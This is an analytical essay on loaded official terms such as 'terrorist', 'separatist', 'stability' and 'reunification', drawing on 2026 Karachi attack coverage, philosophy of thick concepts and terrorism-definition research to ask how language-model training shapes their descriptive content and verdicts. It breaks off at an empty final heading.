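# Loaded terms in official political language, and whether prediction can separate their facts from their verdicts in trained models

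## Words that describe and judge at once, and how models learn them

Governments often describe their opponents, borders and public order in words that also judge them. "Terrorist" and "separatist" usually condemn whatever they classify, while "stability" and "reunification" usually commend it. Philosophers call such words thick, and since the 1950s they have argued over whether the description can be separated from the judgement. The question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn these words from text through a procedure that penalises wrong predictions. That procedure might correct a wrong description, but it is less obvious what would correct a judgement.

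### One attack, two words

On the evening of 27 June 2026, gunmen attacked a camp of the Rangers, a Pakistani paramilitary force, in Karachi. Ur Rehman (2026) called the attackers "terrorists" and described the three dead soldiers as "martyred" in *Three soldiers martyred, 3 terrorists killed as security forces foil attack*, a report for the Pakistani channel ARY News. Latif (2026) used "militants" for the attackers and "killed" for the soldiers in *Clearance operation concluded after militants storm security facility in Pakistan's Karachi*, a report for the Turkish agency Anadolu.

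The two reporters agree almost entirely about the events. Both report an explosion at the main gate and an attempt to break through the perimeter. Both say that three attackers died and a fourth, an Afghan national, was captured wounded, and that three Rangers died and four were injured. Both name the group as Jamaat-ul-Ahrar, a splinter of the Pakistani Taliban. Their agreement corroborates the account less than it seems to, since both men took most of it from one statement by the military's press office, the ISPR. But the shared source makes it easier to see that they chose different nouns to describe the same events.

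The reports also differ in which factual claims they include. Ur Rehman passed on the military's description of the group as an Indian proxy, and Latif left it out. That description is true or false whatever one thinks of the attackers, and Arab News' *Pakistan military says 24 militants, four soldiers killed in western provinces* (2026) reports that New Delhi has repeatedly denied such claims. The choice of noun can vary even within a single report. Ur Rehman wrote "militants" further down, and Geo News' *Three Rangers personnel martyred, as many terrorists killed in attack on Karachi* (2026) has "terrorists" in the headline and "militants" in the opening sentence. The state broadcaster used a stronger word than either in the headline of Radio Pakistan's *Rangers foil terrorist attack on Camp in Karachi, kill 3 Kharjis* (2026), which gives the attackers the name of a rebel sect of early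 Islam.

The Press Trust of India, a news agency, revised its casualty figures for an attack in Karachi. Its early report, published as ETV Bharat's *Pak* (2026), cited a security source for six dead attackers and put the number of dead soldiers at four. Its later report, published as Daily Excelsior's *Terror attack in Karachi, 6 killed*, followed the army and gave three dead attackers and three dead soldiers. The figures changed, but both reports use the word "terrorists" for the dead attackers.

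Governments contest the nouns that news outlets use for attackers. Pakistan's information minister, Attaullah Tarar, objected when the Turkish broadcaster TRT World called the Karachi attackers "militants". "Terrorists must not be called by any other name," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *Terrorists must not be called 'militants': Tarar* (2026). The remarks the paper printed disputed nothing else in the broadcaster's account. India, Pakistan's rival, had made the same complaint to the BBC in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir. India Today NE's *Government protests BBC's Pahalgam coverage, rejects 'militants' term for terrorists* describes a formal letter and a promise to monitor the BBC's reporting. In Washington, the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced "militants" with "terrorists" in a New York Times headline about Pahalgam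 and posted the result, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US House Panel Slams NYT Headline on Pahalgam Terror Attack*.

Tarar did offer a reason that sounds factual, saying the attackers had killed "innocent people". But the dead the military counted were paramilitary personnel, and some definitions of terrorism cover only violence against civilians. Part of his complaint therefore depends on the word's criteria, and the rest is about how strongly a reporter should condemn. He combined the two, which the word makes very easy to do.

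### Thick and thin terms

Words that describe and judge at once are easier to study when no government polices them. If you call an act "wrong", a listener learns that you condemn it but almost nothing about what happened, which might have been a lie or a broken promise. If you call it "cruel", the listener also learns that somebody suffered, and that whoever caused the suffering either meant to or did not care.

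A thin term, such as "wrong", evaluates and says little else, while a thick term, such as "cruel", also gives a substantial description. The descriptive part of "cruel" is the set of conditions an act must meet to count as cruel, so far as anyone can state them without judging the act. Its verdict is the condemnation a speaker conveys by using the word. A verdict can also be favourable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which describes her as willing to face risk and evaluates her positively for it.

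The qualification "so far as anyone can state them" matters because philosophers have no neutral test for what counts as pure description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* instead counts words as descriptive if people would generally place them on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought", and counts all other words as evaluative. This works well enough for "square" or "gold", but it is unclear which side "honest" belongs on.

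Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He adapted it from "thick description", which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle and Geertz, a thick description of what people do included their intentions and the local significance of their acts, but it didn't have to evaluate anything. Williams added the evaluation. He called a thick concept "guided by the world", because its correct application depends on how things are, and "action-guiding", because its application often gives someone a reason to act. He thought that thin concepts, such as "wrong", only guide action. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts would object that the world also guides the use of "wrong", so it is safer to distinguish thick concepts from thin ones by how much they describe.

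Williams also saw that many thick concepts belong to particular societies. "Chaste" has a point only within a certain sexual morality, and a society without that morality may have no such concept. An official vocabulary similarly belongs to a particular society, but a ministry may also enforce its use.

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare separated words that are primarily evaluative, such as "good", from words that are evaluative only secondarily. He later identified the first group with thin words and the second with thick words, names that came into use after his book. In 1958 Philippa Foot used a thick word, "rude", to attack the doctrine that no evaluation follows from a plain description. She held that nobody can consistently accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect and deny that it is rude. Since "rude" condemns, a condemnation would follow from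 a description.

Hare replied in 1963 that the same reasoning, applied to an ethnic slur, would oblige anyone who accepts that a man is German to despise him. People who do not share the contempt state the same fact with the word "German". Foot had, in a way, anticipated this reply. A person who dislikes the word "prune" may insist on "dried plum", but the fruit is still a prune.

Neither point settles what to call the men in Karachi. If Hare is right, a reader can accept every figure in the ISPR's statement without having to share the condemnation in "terrorist". If Foot is right, an editor who avoids the word has not shown that it does not apply to the attackers. John McDowell raised a harder problem in 1981. He argued that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative point of "chaste" could not work out which new cases the word covers. On his view, no one could learn the descriptive part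 by itself.

### What training penalises

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and make it predict each token from the ones before it.

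Given a sentence that begins "Security forces killed three", the model might give some probability to "terrorists", some to "militants", some to "attackers" and a little to thousands of other words. The training procedure then computes a penalty based on the word the author wrote, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this word would receive a higher probability in the same place. It repeats this step across the whole collection. The usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that occurred. If the model gave "terrorists" a probability of one half and the author wrote "terrorists", the loss is about 0.69.

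Next-word training compares the model's prediction with the text, without checking conditions in the camp in Karachi. If a newspaper printed a false death toll, the false toll is the right answer for that sentence. Developers can also train a model to forecast events and score its forecasts against what then happens, so that the target comes more directly from the world. The term "predictive pressure" covers both correction from the next word and correction from the event.

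Pretraining produces a system that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers shape how the model responds to users in a later stage called post-training. They may have people write good answers for it to imitate, or have people or other models rate its answers, and then adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Because this stage trains the model toward what somebody prefers, a rater who marks an answer down for saying "militants" influences the verdict directly, with no prediction about the world involved. When a finished chatbot calls the Karachi attackers terrorists, readers therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether the habit came from the pretraining text or from the people who rated its answers.

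If training penalizes error, which part of an official term can be wrong: the conditions under which it applies, or the approval or condemnation it expresses?

The two reports from the Press Trust of India show why the answer is not obvious. A model incurs a loss if it expects six dead attackers where the text has three, and also if it expects "militants" where this agency wrote "terrorists". With Latif's report, it would incur a loss for expecting "terrorists" instead of "militants". The size of the loss does not depend on whether the attackers deserve condemnation, but this alone does not show that pretraining leaves verdicts unaffected.

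Verdicts affect what people do, and those effects show up in text. After the attack, the ISPR promised "retribution operations". Pakistan announced an operation and strikes on the frontier a day after the attack, according to PBS's *Pakistan says it carried out ground operation strikes along Afghan border*. A model that had learned the facts of the attack but not how Pakistani officials regarded the attackers would predict the following week's news badly. Prediction therefore rewards a model for learning who condemns what, but this doesn't show whether it also rewards the model for condemning those things itself.

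### Predicting a word, applying it and judging by it

A model may do at least three things with a thick term, and people who discuss bias in chatbots easily run them together.

A model may predict that others will use a loaded term. A well-trained model should predict "terrorist" after the opening of a Radio Pakistan item and assign more probability to "militant" after the opening of an Anadolu item. Reporters do something similar when they quote. In November 2026 Arab News used "militants" in its own voice but quoted a military statement about "FAH terrorists". FAH is the Pakistani authorities' label for Baloch separatist groups that they accuse of taking Indian support. Readers do not take the quotation for the newspaper's opinion.

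A model may also apply the term to cases, reading an account of violence with the labels removed and no outlet's house style as a clue, then saying whether the act was terrorism. To do this, it needs some grasp of the conditions for using the word. It must also decide whose usage to follow, because those conditions vary between states and between legal definitions. A model could predict the word well but apply it badly if it had learned only that certain broadcasters write "terrorist" about certain groups, whatever the groups have done.

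A model may also judge by the term, meaning that the word itself changes what the model approves, condemns or recommends. For example, it might advise a harsher sentence for "terrorists" than for "militants" when the two descriptions are otherwise identical. This is a claim about the model's outputs and does not require it to feel anything. Judging by a term and applying it accurately can also occur separately. A clerk may apply a statute's definition of an offence accurately while thinking that the offence should not exist, and a zealot may condemn everyone who bears a label without being able to say who ought to bear it.

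When a chatbot writes "Terrorists attacked the camp", it could be repeating the most common wording in its training text, making a considered classification, or expressing a condemnation that its later advice will rest on. One sentence seldom shows which of these it is doing. Asking the model whether the attack was wrong is of limited help, because the answer is also a word that the model has learned to predict.

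*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, suggests that results depend partly on the form of the test. The researchers first identified attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in a text to another, that mattered when they read a model's judgement from words such as "good" and "wrong". They then gave the models a choice between two versions of a situation, with no evaluative word in the prompt or the answer. In ten of twelve models, the same heads accounted for more of the model's preference in moral choices than in a control task (44% against 15% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). But the models differed, and the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only and conclude that their findings carry over to choices only in part. If findings based on words such as "wrong" carry over only partly to choices,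 a model's fluent use of "terrorist" is weak evidence of what it would recommend doing to the people described that way.

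## What "terrorist", "separatist", "stability" and "reunification" describe, and what verdict each carries

To test whether a model applies "terrorist" correctly, a researcher needs an account of correct use. Written definitions of "terrorist" are plentiful. Official definitions of "separatist", "stability" and "reunification" are rarer, and most people learn these words from how others use them. Using any of the four also involves an assumption. Calling someone a "separatist", for instance, presupposes a larger whole to separate from, and a listener can accept this without noticing it.

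### Criteria for "terrorist"

The Global Terrorism Database, which a research consortium called START runs at the University of Maryland, holds records of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. An incident has to meet three conditions to get in, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). Somebody must have intended it, it must involve violence or an immediate threat of violence (damage to property is enough), and the perpetrators must not be a state. It must then meet at least two of three further criteria:

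- The act aims at a political, economic, religious or social goal.
- There is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to an audience larger than the immediate victims.
- The act falls outside legitimate warfare, which START ties to international humanitarian law and its protection of non-combatants.

The attack on the Rangers' camp in Karachi probably qualifies as terrorism under this definition. The attackers belonged to an armed group with political aims, and an assault on a garrison in Pakistan's largest city plausibly sends a message to people outside it. The third criterion is doubtful because the dead were paramilitaries, but two are enough. The attack can therefore qualify whether or not the victims were "innocent people", as Pakistan's information minister called them. START's coders might still mark it as possible insurgency in the field "Doubt Terrorism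 Proper".

Someone could check almost all of this without deciding how bad the attack was. START uses even "legitimate" in a legal sense, and a lawyer can apply the law of war without approving of it. The database therefore comes fairly close to stating only the descriptive part of "terrorist". Its most debatable choice is to leave out governments. START says the database does not cover "state terrorism", a phrase that would make no sense if only non-state groups could commit terrorism.

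Other researchers classify the same violence differently. The Political Instability Task Force, a US government-funded research group, records deliberate killings of civilians in wider conflicts as "atrocities", and its description of the dataset doesn't restrict the killers to non-state groups. The defence-data company Janes classifies many of its events by "non-state armed group", according to its *Help Centre*. When Özturan, a political scientist, combined the Global Terrorism Database with a leading database of armed conflict to study Türkiye, she needed a way to remove duplicates, because one event can appear in both. HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism* gives two totals for 2022, 3,955 incidents and 6,701 deaths from one source and 7,341 incidents and 21,943 deaths from another, and attributes such gaps mainly to differences in definition and data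 collection.

"Terrorist" now carries a verdict of severe condemnation, but it did not always. Krause, Özturan and Young (2024) point out in *How Students and the Public Define Terrorism* that French revolutionaries and nineteenth-century anarchists sometimes accepted the label. Almost no perpetrator welcomes it now. The description has also changed, since in the 1790s the word referred to a revolutionary state and its guillotines, which the Maryland database would exclude.

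In official use, "terrorist" also implies that the attacker had no right to use force, a right people usually presume soldiers to have. This is one reason Northern Ireland is a hard case. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, overstates the contrast when it claims that people always labelled violent members of the Irish Republican Army terrorists but did not do the same for members of the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group. Britain did ban the UDA in 1992, though the group had existed for about two decades by then. The British statute of 1974 defined terrorism as "the use of violence for political ends", which covers both organisations equally well and would also cover much of what armies do. The same essay notes that after the Belfast Agreement of 1998, some of the people once labelled terrorists became known as politicians.

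### Lists of terrorists

Many governments keep lists of terrorist organisations, and listing a group has legal consequences such as frozen assets. A listing is partly a judgement about what the group has done. Under American law, the secretary of state may designate a group a "foreign terrorist organization" if it is foreign, if it engages in terrorism or keeps the capability and intent to do so, and if it threatens American nationals or national security. The last condition concerns the group's relation to the United States, so two groups could carry out identical attacks and only one of them meet it.

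Governments that agree on the events still differ on which groups they list as terrorist. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union list Hamas, as Krause and colleagues note, while the United Nations and most countries do not.

The Syrian armed group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is a recent and unusually clear example of the difference between legal status and past conduct. HTS grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. It led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and its leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, became interim president. In August 2026 the US State Department removed HTS from its list of "Specially Designated Global Terrorists", having already revoked its status as a foreign terrorist organization, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Eases Restrictions On Commercial Engagement With Syria*. The department also ended Syria's own designation as a state sponsor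 of terrorism (Watkins 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*).

Explaining the decision to take Syria off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of giving Syrians "a path to prosperity", according to Herrington (2026), in *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. Sky News Arabia's *واشنطن تعدل لوائح العقوبات بعد شطب سوريا من قائمة الإرهاب* reports that the legal ground was a statement to Congress in July that Syria's government had not supported international terrorism in the previous six months and had promised not to do so. Neither reason bears on whether the attacks HTS and its predecessor carried out in the 2010s were terrorism. Someone who memorised the American lists in 2024 could still describe every bombing correctly, but would now be wrong about the group's legal status.

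A delisting also doesn't oblige anyone to stop using the word "terrorist". AhlulBayt News Agency's *Trump delists top Al Qaeda militants from terrorist list*, a report hostile to the new Syrian government, still describes al-Sharaa as an "ex-Al Qaeda terrorist". The agency is a poor guide to the facts of the war, but its wording shows that the verdict can remain in use after the legal designation is removed.

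### What the public calls terrorism

Written definitions of terrorism rarely mention the attacker's religion or ethnicity. Huff and Kertzer (2018), in *How the Public Defines Terrorism*, tested whether ordinary Americans consider them. In a conjoint survey experiment, they showed 1,400 adults short descriptions of incidents and asked whether each was terrorism. They randomly varied the tactic, casualties, target, location, perpetrator and motive to estimate how much each affected people's answers.

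The tactic mattered more than the death toll. Respondents were more likely to apply the word "terrorism" to a bombing that killed nobody than to a shooting that killed two people. Whether the target was civilian or military made little difference, although many legal definitions depend on that distinction.

The experiment also let the two researchers estimate how people would classify a real attack under different descriptions. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Huff and Kertzer (2017) took an incident with the general features of the shooting at a Las Vegas concert that October:

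| Description of the attacker | Estimated chance that the public calls it terrorism |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Motivated by policy goals | 66% |
| Motivated by policy goals, and Muslim | 73% |

Most of the rise from 35% to 73% isn't prejudice about who the attacker is. A political goal is one of the Maryland database's criteria, so a respondent who switches to "terrorism" on learning of one is using the word much as researchers do. The attacker's religion, which isn't part of any standard definition, adds seven points in this example. Huff and Kertzer (2017) also reported, on the journal's website, that estimates for the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, run from about 30% to 82%. That range combines the effects of motive, foreign ties, mental health and religion, so it doesn't measure the effect of identity alone.

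The seven-point difference might still reflect a guess about facts. Krause and colleagues warn that people may treat one attribute as a sign of another, as when they associate bombs with political organisations. That explanation is weaker here because the description already states the political motive, but respondents could still be inferring links to an organisation. When Krause and colleagues asked students and members of the public to write their own definitions, almost none mentioned religion. If religion affects how people apply the word, most of them are either unaware of it or unwilling to say so.

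The effect of identity looks larger in another American experiment. The Monkey Cage's *Should Robert Bowers, the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting suspect, be called a terrorist* (2018) reports that participants were 18 percentage points more likely to call a suspect a terrorist when he was described as Arab than when his ethnicity was unstated, while describing him as white made no significant difference. When the suspect also belonged to an extremist group, 58% called the Islamist a terrorist and 9.5% called the white supremacist one. This last comparison varied both ethnicity and ideology, so it can't separate their effects.

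Skiple, Sohlberg and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in northern Europe. For *Public Perceptions of What Qualifies as Terrorism Across Similar Countries*, they ran a modified version of Huff and Kertzer's experiment with 6,013 people in Norway, Sweden and Iceland. Describing the attacker as a right-wing extremist made people in all three countries 13 to 15 percentage points more likely to call the attack terrorism, while describing him as Muslim made no significant difference in Norway or Sweden. The word "extremist" may have contributed, but "left-wing extremist" had no comparable effect. Skiple and colleagues suspect that people were influenced by the memory of 2011, when a far-right attacker killed 77 people in Norway.

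People also judge by whose side the attacker is on. In surveys cited by Krause and colleagues, Israeli Jews and Palestinians each applied the label far more readily to the other community's attacks. Schoon and Beck (2021) analysed media coverage of 746 groups in 589,779 news articles and found that a group's methods also affect whether it is classified as terrorist.

This makes it harder to argue that training could correct what "terrorist" describes. If American writing follows American survey answers, training a model to predict that writing would reward learning the seven-point difference for religion as well as the eighteen-point difference for motive, because both are patterns in how people use the word, however it is defined.

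### "Separatist" and "independence movement"

A separatist, roughly, wants to take a territory out of the state that governs it, either to found a new state or to join another. It is less clear whether the word covers people who want only autonomy within the state. The usual verdict is disapproval, though how much depends on the language and the speaker. Scholars writing in English often use "separatist" without apparent hostility, while Chinese officials use *fenlie* ("splitting") as an accusation.

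"Separatist" implies that the existing state is the natural whole. "Independence movement" can refer to the same people but suggests a nation that already has some claim to govern itself. Neither assumption follows from the fact that people want a new border.

The Scottish and Catalan independence movements have nearly the same aim, but Britain consented to a vote and Spain prosecuted the organisers of one, so a description of the aim alone would leave out what the governments objected to. In 2014 Scots voted on the question "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and about 55% voted no. Opponents of the Scottish National Party sometimes call its members separatists, but the ballot paper used the party's preferred adjective, "independent". Spain's government regarded the Catalan referendum of 2017 as illegal, and in 2019 the Supreme Court convicted nine Catalan leaders of sedition.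 In Spanish, *independentista* is the ordinary word for their politics and *separatista* is the hostile one.

A Catalan who wants independence can agree that the descriptive content of "separatist" fits them and still reject the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses thick terms that a speaker finds "objectionable" because they embody values the speaker rejects, as an atheist might find "blasphemous". Many of the people whom "separatist" describes most accurately find it objectionable for this reason.

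Turkish officials have long called the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) a "separatist terrorist organisation", but "separatist" has become doubtful as a description. The PKK began its armed campaign in 1984 for an independent Kurdish state, and by the mid-2000s it had replaced that aim with self-government within existing borders. Officials who kept the word could defend it by saying that the change was tactical, or that autonomy would lead to secession anyway, and those are factual claims about the group's intentions. But if no evidence about those intentions would make them drop the word, they are no longer using it to describe an aim.

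In eastern Ukraine, it was unclear who the separatists were. From 2014, many news reports called the armed groups in Donetsk and Luhansk "pro-Russian separatists", a phrase that suggests a local movement with foreign sympathies. Kyiv called them terrorists and stressed Moscow's role. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights announced that it had found Russia to have had effective control, since May 2014, over the areas those groups held. Given that finding, "separatist" made the groups sound more local than they were, even if many of the fighters did want the region to secede from Ukraine. Evidence can correct this error without anyone having to approve or disapprove of secession.

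### "Stability"

"Stable" means tending to stay the same or to return to the same state after a disturbance, and the word is largely uninformative unless readers know what is supposed to stay the same. In political writing, "stability" commonly refers to low levels of violence, the survival of a government, or public order in the sense of no street protests or strikes. These often occur together, which is probably why writers seldom specify which they mean.

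"Stability" can mean that a government survives or that a country is at peace, and during most of its civil war Syria had the first without the second. Assad's government survived 13 years of that war, then fell within days. KSL's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* now reports "hopes of eventual stability" under al-Sharaa. The word must mean an end to civil war and insurgency there, because if it meant the survival of governments, al-Sharaa would have ended stability by overthrowing Assad.

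Kazakhstan in January 2022 is a harder case. Protests over fuel prices turned violent, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said he had told security forces to shoot to kill without warning. A Russian-led alliance sent troops to "stabilise" the country. The government survived and the protests ended, but officials later said more than 200 people had died. Whether stability had returned depends on whether one judges it by the government's survival, the end of the protests or the number of deaths.

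"Stability" remains ambiguous even when it is measured. One of the World Bank's governance indicators, "Political Stability and Absence of Violence/Terrorism", combines perceptions of political instability and political violence in one score. The Political Instability Task Force counts "adverse regime changes" among its instability events but excludes abrupt moves from autocracy towards democracy. There are good analytical reasons for that exclusion, but the coders have to judge which changes are adverse before they can count them, so the measurement already includes some of the verdict.

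"Stability" ordinarily carries mild approval, which assumes that the present order is worth keeping, so it is usually right to ask whose order is meant. Officials in China speak of *weiwen*, "maintaining stability", for work that includes policing petitioners and preventing protests, many of which threaten neither lives nor the government. Speakers can also withdraw the approval quite easily by choosing another word. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, promised officials "stability of cadres", meaning that they would keep their posts. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was describing much the same thing when he called the results of that era "stagnation".

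Some claims about stability are clearly proved wrong. On 25 January 2011, as mass protests began in Cairo, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that "the Egyptian government is stable". President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later. A forecaster who made that kind of error would score very badly under log loss. But Mubarak's fall could not show whether it would have been good for him to stay.

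### "Reunification"

"Reunification" describes two or more territories coming under one government after a period apart. The prefix "re-" means that they were once together, which historians can confirm or refute. The four best-known modern cases differ in how the territories were united before, and not all of their official terms contain the prefix.

| Case | Earlier unity | Separation | Official word | Does it contain "again"? |
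|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | One state from 1871 | Occupation from 1945, two states from 1949 | *Einheit* (unity) in the 1990 treaty; *Wiedervereinigung* is also common | Not in *Einheit*; yes in *Wiedervereinigung* |
| Korea | One kingdom for centuries, then one Japanese colony | Occupation zones from 1945, two states from 1948 | *tongil* | No |
| Taiwan and mainland China | Under the Qing dynasty until 1895, and the Republic of China from 1945 to 1949 | 1949 | *tongyi*; Beijing's English is "reunification" | Not in Chinese; yes in English |
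| Crimea and Russia | Under the Russian Empire from 1783, then Soviet Russia | Transfer to Soviet Ukraine in 1954 | *vossoyedinenie* | Yes |

Germany fits the word "reunification" best, although the country that emerged in October 1990 was smaller than the Germany of 1937, whose eastern provinces had gone to Poland and the Soviet Union. The prefix "re-" could suggest a claim to those provinces. The treaty between the two German states referred instead to establishing German unity, and a separate treaty with the wartime Allies confirmed the existing borders.

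In Taiwan's case, the factual claim in "reunification" depends on what "China" means. The People's Republic, founded in 1949, has never governed the island, so there is nothing to reunify if "China" means that state. If it means a country that continued through the Qing dynasty and both republics, the two sides were together as late as 1949. Historians can agree on every date and still disagree about this, because the answer depends on what makes a state or a country the same one over time.

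The official English term also implies more than the Chinese one. *Tongyi* means "to unify" or "unification", and Chinese schoolbooks use it for the Qin conquest of 221 BC, which they treat as the country's first unification. Beijing's 2022 policy paper on Taiwan has *tongyi* in its Chinese title and "Reunification" in its English one. Taiwan's government generally writes "unification" in English. The Chinese wording still isn't neutral, because the usual fuller phrase is *zuguo tongyi*, "unification of the motherland", and "motherland" implies what "re-" implies in English. A model that learned the two languages as word-for-word equivalents would attach this presupposition to the wrong word.

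Crimea shows how little an earlier union can establish about whether a "reunification" is legitimate. Russia is correct that Crimea belonged to the Russian Empire and later to Soviet Russia. But Russian troops already controlled the peninsula when the referendum on joining Russia was held in March 2014, and that month the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. If Ukraine recovered Crimea, it could also call that "reunification", because the two were together from 1954 to 2014.

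"Reunification" carries approval, partly because the prefix "re-" presents a change of rule as a repair. People can still use the word for something they oppose. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, spoke of German reunification while trying to slow it down. North Korea promised reunification for decades, but Kim Jong Un renounced it as a goal at the end of 2023, although Korea's shared past had not changed. Satellite images soon showed that the Arch of Reunification in Pyongyang was gone.

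### Wording by instruction

Officials sometimes choose these words for writers. In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), Michael Schoenhals, a historian of China, described how the Communist Party's propaganda authorities told editors which set political phrases, called *tifa* ("formulations"), to use and which to drop. He argued that restricting the form of what people said also restricted its content. A change of formulation could announce a change of policy, so insiders read small differences closely. Later style rules at Xinhua, the state news agency, required reporters to put the titles of Taiwan's officials in quotation marks, which denies the legitimacy of their offices without giving an argument.

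Other governments also issue instructions on wording, with varying force. In February 2022 Russia's media regulator ordered outlets to stop calling the attack on Ukraine a "war" or an "invasion", under threat of being blocked. In 2008 the US Department of Homeland Security circulated a paper advising officials against religious labels such as "jihadist", partly because such words might flatter the people they described. Officials could ignore that advice at little risk. In both countries, though, a word's frequency in official text is a poor measure of how many writers independently thought it was the right word.

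### Slurs, euphemisms and other similar words

"Terrorist" condemns whoever it names, as a slur does, but no common neutral word has the same range. "Militant", for example, also covers people whom no one would call terrorists. A slur for a nationality usually has a neutral counterpart that picks out the same people, such as "German" in R. M. Hare's example. Pakistan's official term "Kharji" is closer to a slur, because replacing it with the name of the armed group removes the religious insult and keeps the reference about the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether slurs and thick terms work in the same way remains controversial.

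A euphemism works by leaving out description. "Enhanced interrogation", the American government's phrase for methods that included waterboarding, is too vague for a listener to picture what happened. "Maintaining stability" can work the same way when it refers to detaining a petitioner, though "stability" by itself is not a euphemism.

A legal status such as "Specially Designated Global Terrorist" applies because an authority has decided that it does, and ends when the authority reverses that decision. No such reversal can make "terrorist" in its everyday sense stop applying. Much confusion comes from citing the legal status as proof that someone is a terrorist in the everyday sense, or from treating a delisting as a finding that they never were one.

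The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced "essentially contested concepts" in 1956 for words such as "democracy" and "art", whose proper use people dispute endlessly without simply being mistaken. Skiple and colleagues call terrorism "a famously contested concept", which is true in the loose sense that people keep disputing it. But Gallie also required that the word credit someone with a valued achievement, and that rival users trace their versions to an exemplar they all acknowledged. "Terrorism" doesn't meet these conditions, because hardly anyone wants to be credited with it or claims to practise its true form. Some thick terms, such as "democracy", are also essentially contested, but endless dispute over a word isn't enough to show that it meets Gallie's test.

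Dual-character concepts have two standards for membership. A professional sculptor is an artist by one standard, but may not be a "true artist" by the other if the work falls short of what art should be. Adding "true" to a word is a rough test for this kind of concept. "Stability" and "reunification" both partly fit the pattern, since "that isn't true stability" is a familiar complaint about quiet dictatorships, and Germans were still discussing "inner unity" long after formal reunification in 1990. "He isn't a true terrorist" mostly sounds like a remark about commitment or competence, and doesn't suggest an ideal that terrorists ought to live up to.

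"Terrorist" in its everyday sense fits the philosophers' category best. It has substantial criteria, and nearly everyone who uses it is condemning someone. "Separatist" fits only partly, because its description is fairly clear but its verdict varies between languages and between a scholar and a prosecutor. "Reunification" has a definite description and usually sounds approving, but opponents of the policy can use it without contradicting themselves, so the approval may come more from the policy's supporters than from the word. "Stability" is the weakest fit. Until somebody specifies what is stable, it describes too little for anyone to check, and once they do, people can often use the word without approving.

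## How a verdict is attached to a word

The word "reunification" usually carries approval. On what philosophers call the semantic view, that approval is part of the word's meaning, as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". People who stop approving of what a word describes would then have to stop applying the word or change what it means. On the pragmatic view, the approval comes only from how people use the word and depends on assumptions that speakers share, so it could fade while the meaning stayed the same.

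The two views also differ over what is wrong with an undeserved verdict. If condemnation is part of what "terrorist" means, the sentence "He is a terrorist" is false when the man has done nothing bad. If the condemnation comes only from how people use the word, the same sentence could be true but misleading, and checking whether it is true would not reveal the problem.

### Kyle's case for the semantic view

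Someone who says "Nancy is generous" seems committed to the claim that Nancy is good in some way, though not that she is good overall. Kyle (2013) asks why in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* He starts with a weaker kind of connection, which philosophers call conversational implicature. "Some students attended" suggests that not all did, because a listener assumes the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The speaker can state the suggestion explicitly without sounding repetitive ("some students attended, but not all") and can also withdraw it ("in fact, all of them did").

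Speakers can't naturally add or deny "good in a way" after calling someone "generous". "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds redundant. "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" sounds nearly as bad as "Jack is a bachelor, and he's not unmarried". Kyle concludes that "generous" entails "good in a way", and he finds the same pattern in "kind", "courageous", "brutal" and "murder".

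He also rejects two other explanations. "Generous" doesn't work like "yet". In "Smith hasn't arrived yet", "yet" conveys by convention that someone expects Smith, but a speaker can add "but he is expected" without redundancy. Nor does a speaker who calls Nancy generous simply take her goodness for granted. A speaker who says either "Smith regrets drinking" or "Smith doesn't regret drinking" takes it for granted that Smith drank, but a speaker who says "Nancy isn't generous" doesn't take it for granted that she is good.

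Ebenezer Scrooge, who despises generosity, could presumably say that Nancy is generous and not good in any way. Kyle replies that "good in a way" depends on context. A clerk at a bus station can truthfully say that there isn't any way to get to New Haven, meaning by bus, while a clerk at a petrol station can truthfully say that there is. Similarly, people who all despise generosity may not count it among the ways of being good they have in mind. This reply is coherent, but it limits what the test can show about political language, because the contradiction appears only when speakers are presumed to share the value, and a government and its opponents often don't.

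"Terrorist" passes Kyle's test more easily than the other official terms. "He is a terrorist, and he's not bad in any way" is about as odd as his own examples. But "she is a separatist, and she's not bad in any way" and "the country is stable, and that isn't good in any way" are ordinary English sentences. Kyle allows for such words, accepting that his argument may not cover slurs, or words such as "unorthodox" that people use for both praise and blame.

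### Words that people refuse to use

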